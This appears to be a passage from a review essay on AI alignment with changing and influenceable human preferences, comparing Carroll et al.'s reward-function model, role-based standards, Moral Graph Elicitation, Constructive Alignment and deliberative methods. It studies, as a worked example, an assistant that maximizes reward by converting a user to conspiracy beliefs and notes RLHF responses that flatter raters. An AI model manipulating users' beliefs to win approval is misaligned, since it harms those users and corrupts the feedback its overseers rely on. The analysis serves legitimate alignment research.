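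### Which Bob should the assistant please?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the loop mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single, fixed reward function. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge the assistant. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the modeler must also choose which θ to use to score each step, a choice the usual model leaves implicit.

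In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original state.

| Bob's state | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the assistant acts three times. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring.

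| State used for scoring | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's state at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's state at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob's state at the end | 300 | 30 |

An assistant trained to score each step by Bob's preferences at that step will accept one bad score to make him easier to please, even though this scoring seems to respect the person living through it. Over two steps, it would leave him alone, because that totals 20 and influencing him totals 0. Over three or more steps, influencing him gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, influencing them becomes the best policy once the assistant plans far enough ahead.

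Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement now but reduces their trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Final preferences are appealing because people often judge an experience more accurately once it is over. In Bob's case, though, they are the worst choice. Under this target, the assistant should convert him even if it acts only once, because he will approve once he is a believer. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this target, because raters judge a response after it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them. The resemblance is only partial, since a rater sees one short exchange, and the same paper also lists standard RLHF among the methods that optimize only one step ahead.

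Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his original state. But if he starts as a believer, the assistant must keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers. This also doesn't always prevent influence. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though it scores −10 per step by his new preferences.

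The remaining option is to target the preferences Bob would endorse if he had better information and time to think. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts this as a partial answer for people who change their minds because they learned something. It helps less when someone takes up a new way of life or slowly drifts, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Somebody also has to work out what Bob would think on reflection, and neither the earlier Bob nor the later one can confirm the answer.

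Carroll and colleagues offer a cautious alternative in which the assistant may influence a person only if every version of that person would judge the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. For Bob, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

Diana is the hardest example for any general rule. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but if it does she will feel energetic and be glad of it. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but the two have identical scores, so no formula that uses only the scores can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends on what the model leaves out. Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana doesn't, and Diana has a trainer, whereas Bob never asked to be taught conspiracy theories. The proposed replacements for fixed preferences can be read as attempts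 to put some of this information back.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. They argue that developers already do the first part of this without admitting it. When raters judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful, they are assessing how good it is as a reply of that kind, not reporting what they want from life. On this view, raters' preferences are evidence from which a model learns a standard, and it is a mistake to treat them as the target itself.

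For a general assistant, they sketch the standard of a good human assistant, who admits being unsure what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. This standard distinguishes Bob from Diana, because nudging a tired client is part of a trainer's job. But a good assistant might give either the warm reply or the blunt one, so a rater would still have to choose.

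The role also determines whose view counts. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The result is a fair measure of what users would enjoy, but using it to decide what the model should do leaves out the copyright holders, to whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might give a veto. For judgements of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups most exposed to it, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These are also voting rules, but with unequal votes, so somebody has to decide whose votes count more.

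If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own system, provided it hardly affects outsiders. For systems that do affect outsiders, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also propose using standards that people would hypothetically agree to, so that people don't have to bargain. Relying on hypothetical agreement is the weakest part of the proposal, because a developer can check a guess about what people would accept only by asking them, and until then the developer is deciding on their behalf.

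Their best argument is that people will agree on principles more easily than on a common scale for comparing everyone's preferences. That is probably true, but it may be because principles are vague. Two people can agree to "respect the user" and still disagree about every reply to the panicking speaker.

### Richer descriptions of values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue mainly that preference data and written principles are too vague. They say that preference data mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and contains no reasons, while a written principle alone leaves too much open to interpretation. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts.

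One proposed alternative to fixed preferences is a "thick" model of value, which restricts what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. One such restriction is that a value must be part of living well. Friendship would qualify, but getting rich would not, because it is a means to other things.

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, and records the answer as a value. Some participants began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended up caring whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other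 would become wiser. These judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that rank highest.

Klingefjord et al. tried this in 2024 with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win. Klingefjord is an author of both papers, so independent confirmation would help. The figure measures whether people accepted the procedure, but an assistant trained on the winning values could still give poor advice.

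The interview is the most worrying step. Somebody who says that the girl should follow the Bible may mean exactly that, and treating the statement as a slogan to get past means taking a position on religion. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with a model, it becomes hard to distinguish what users think from what they accepted at the model's suggestion. They raise this as an objection to written principles, but it also applies to a language model that helps people discover their values, so the interview brings back the feedback loop it was supposed to avoid.

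They make a good case that plain comparisons are not neutral. A developer could show endlessly many pairs, and choosing among them requires some idea of what matters. To learn whether a person values integrity, for example, a developer has to know to ask about choices between truth and kindness. Both approaches therefore rely on a theory of value, and theirs is at least written down. But in their own comparison table, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and Kanwal and Tran complain that the proposal specifies what coherent values would look like without providing a way to train a system on them.

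Replacing preferences with human flourishing, as Ruan proposes for economics, has the same drawback. Ruan says that before anyone can measure flourishing, somebody has to decide whose flourishing counts, along which dimensions, against what baseline, over what period, and by what legitimate procedure.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, is meant to govern how that happens. A developer would still train an assistant to improve users' estimated well-being, but only within five constraints.

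| Constraint | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | How much the person regrets the whole course of events at the end |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast preferences move |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in the factual errors on which preferences depend |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the person's preferences are unclear |

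The third is the easiest to state exactly. Let θₜ be the person's expected preferences at time t with the assistant, and θₜ⁰ the same under some baseline. For a distance measure d, the assistant must satisfy

Σ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B, and d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ δ at every step

where B limits the total influence and δ limits it at any one time.

Reflective endorsement alone would permit converting Bob, because it relies on the judgment of the person he would become. Using final preferences had the same flaw. Adding bounded influence would protect him if the limits were tight, but equally tight limits would stop Diana's trainer. Adding epistemic integrity works better, because it forbids the assistant to make Bob's beliefs less accurate but allows Diana's run. This improves on the earlier model by representing beliefs separately from preferences. Epistemic integrity won't help the panicking speaker, though,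 who can come to depend on reassurance without believing anything false.

For the speaker, the answer depends on the baseline. A developer could estimate one by randomly assigning new users to a warm or a neutral assistant and asking them, at the start and after three months, which kind of reply they want. Suppose the share who want warmth rises from 50% to 70% among users of the warm assistant and from 50% to 52% among users of the neutral one. The warm assistant has then moved preferences by 18 percentage points relative to the neutral one. The experiment wouldn't settle whether 18 points is too many, or whether the right comparison is a neutral assistant, a kind friend or no assistant at all. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. They also admit that comparing with no intervention is wrong when someone's existing preferences come from addiction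 or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone isn't harmless.

This workshop paper describes a problem in control theory but leaves the baseline, the distance measure and all the limits open, and it reports no experiment. The quantities to be controlled are states of mind, which nobody observes directly. A company that set its own limits could make them loose enough to permit whatever its product already does.

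### Discussion before judgement

Some researchers have asked groups of people to work out the standards themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with support across different groups of voters, merged duplicates and reworded the results as principles for an AI judge. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Huang et al. reported in 2024 that a model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and maths.

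It was a serious attempt to let outsiders write the rules, and the disability principle that Anthropic later gave Claude probably came from it. However, participants could only vote on statements or add new ones, and couldn't answer each other. Edelman and colleagues single out one of the results, "The AI should be fun", as impossible to apply consistently.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler et al. described in *Science* in 2024, comes closer to deliberation. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might share, a reward model predicted from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's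 statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together.

A 56% preference is modest, and the mediators in the comparison had to do a difficult job in writing. The convergence is harder to interpret. People may have moved closer together because they heard good reasons, or because a fluent paragraph in the group's name made dissent feel awkward. Elster's worry about conformity applies to both. The participants discussed public policy, so using the method to set standards for an assistant would be an extrapolation.

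The machine predicts individual preferences, combines them with a voting rule and shows people the winner. It therefore has all the same difficulties with combining preferences as reward models, but participants can at least see the result and object to it.

### What preferences still have going for them

The other proposals also come back to comparisons or votes.

| Proposal | Data it needs | Who decides | Where comparison or voting returns |
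|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based standards | Judgements about what suits each role | The people affected, once somebody has identified them | Raters compare replies by the agreed standard |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Interviews about difficult decisions | Participants, within the researchers' definition of a value | Participants compare values in pairs |
| Constructive Alignment | Long-term records of users' preferences and beliefs | Whoever sets the baseline and the limits | Users' choices remain evidence of what they want |
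| Collective Constitutional AI | Proposed rules and votes on them | A sample of the public, and the researchers who edit the rules | People vote on rules, then an AI judge compares replies |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and criticisms | Group members, on a question the organisers choose | Predicted rankings go through a voting rule |

None of these alternatives entirely avoids the original problem. They move it from the preferences to the choice of participants, definitions and baselines. That can still be an improvement, because people can argue about a written standard or a published baseline but not about thousands of unexplained clicks. But the fact that the problem remains weakens the case for abandoning preferences, which have advantages of their own.

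Comparisons are cheap enough that a developer can buy hundreds of thousands, even at Lambert's prices of a dollar or more each, and raters need no training in moral philosophy to make them. An hour-long interview or a three-month follow-up yields far less data for the money, and the people who agree to take part may be less typical.

Using preferences as the target also limits the developer's discretion. A rater who picks the blunt reply doesn't have to justify it. Under the alternatives, a developer who disliked that choice could dismiss it as a mere taste, as unsuited to an assistant's role or as the result of undue influence. Any of these reasons might be correct, but each would also suit the developer. The limit is only partial, because developers already choose the raters, guidelines and pairs, and publish little about them. Still, a developer has to make a visible decision to overrule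 a recorded majority, while adjusting a definition of value may look like routine research.

RLHF has produced useful assistants. As early as 2020, readers preferred summaries from a small RLHF model to human-written ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, strong critics of the method, accept that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know how to trade one consideration against another.

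This evidence consists largely of people approving of a response just after reading it, and the feedback loop corrupts that measurement. This hardly matters for summaries, because reading one is unlikely to change what a person wants from the next. But if somebody confides in an assistant every evening, their immediate approval could keep rising while their life gets worse. Kanwal and Tran's most practical suggestion is that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a summariser needs only ordinary comparisons while a daily companion needs much more.

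Asking a better question may supply part of the extra information needed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Their model can't directly represent what Alice wants to happen when her wants change, but the assistant could ask her on the first day whether it should refuse such a request, remind her of her reasons, or wait an hour and then do as she says. Her answer is a metapreference, and collecting it takes one more question. It would tell the assistant what to do on most evenings, but not on one when Alice says she has thought it over and no longer accepts the arrangement.
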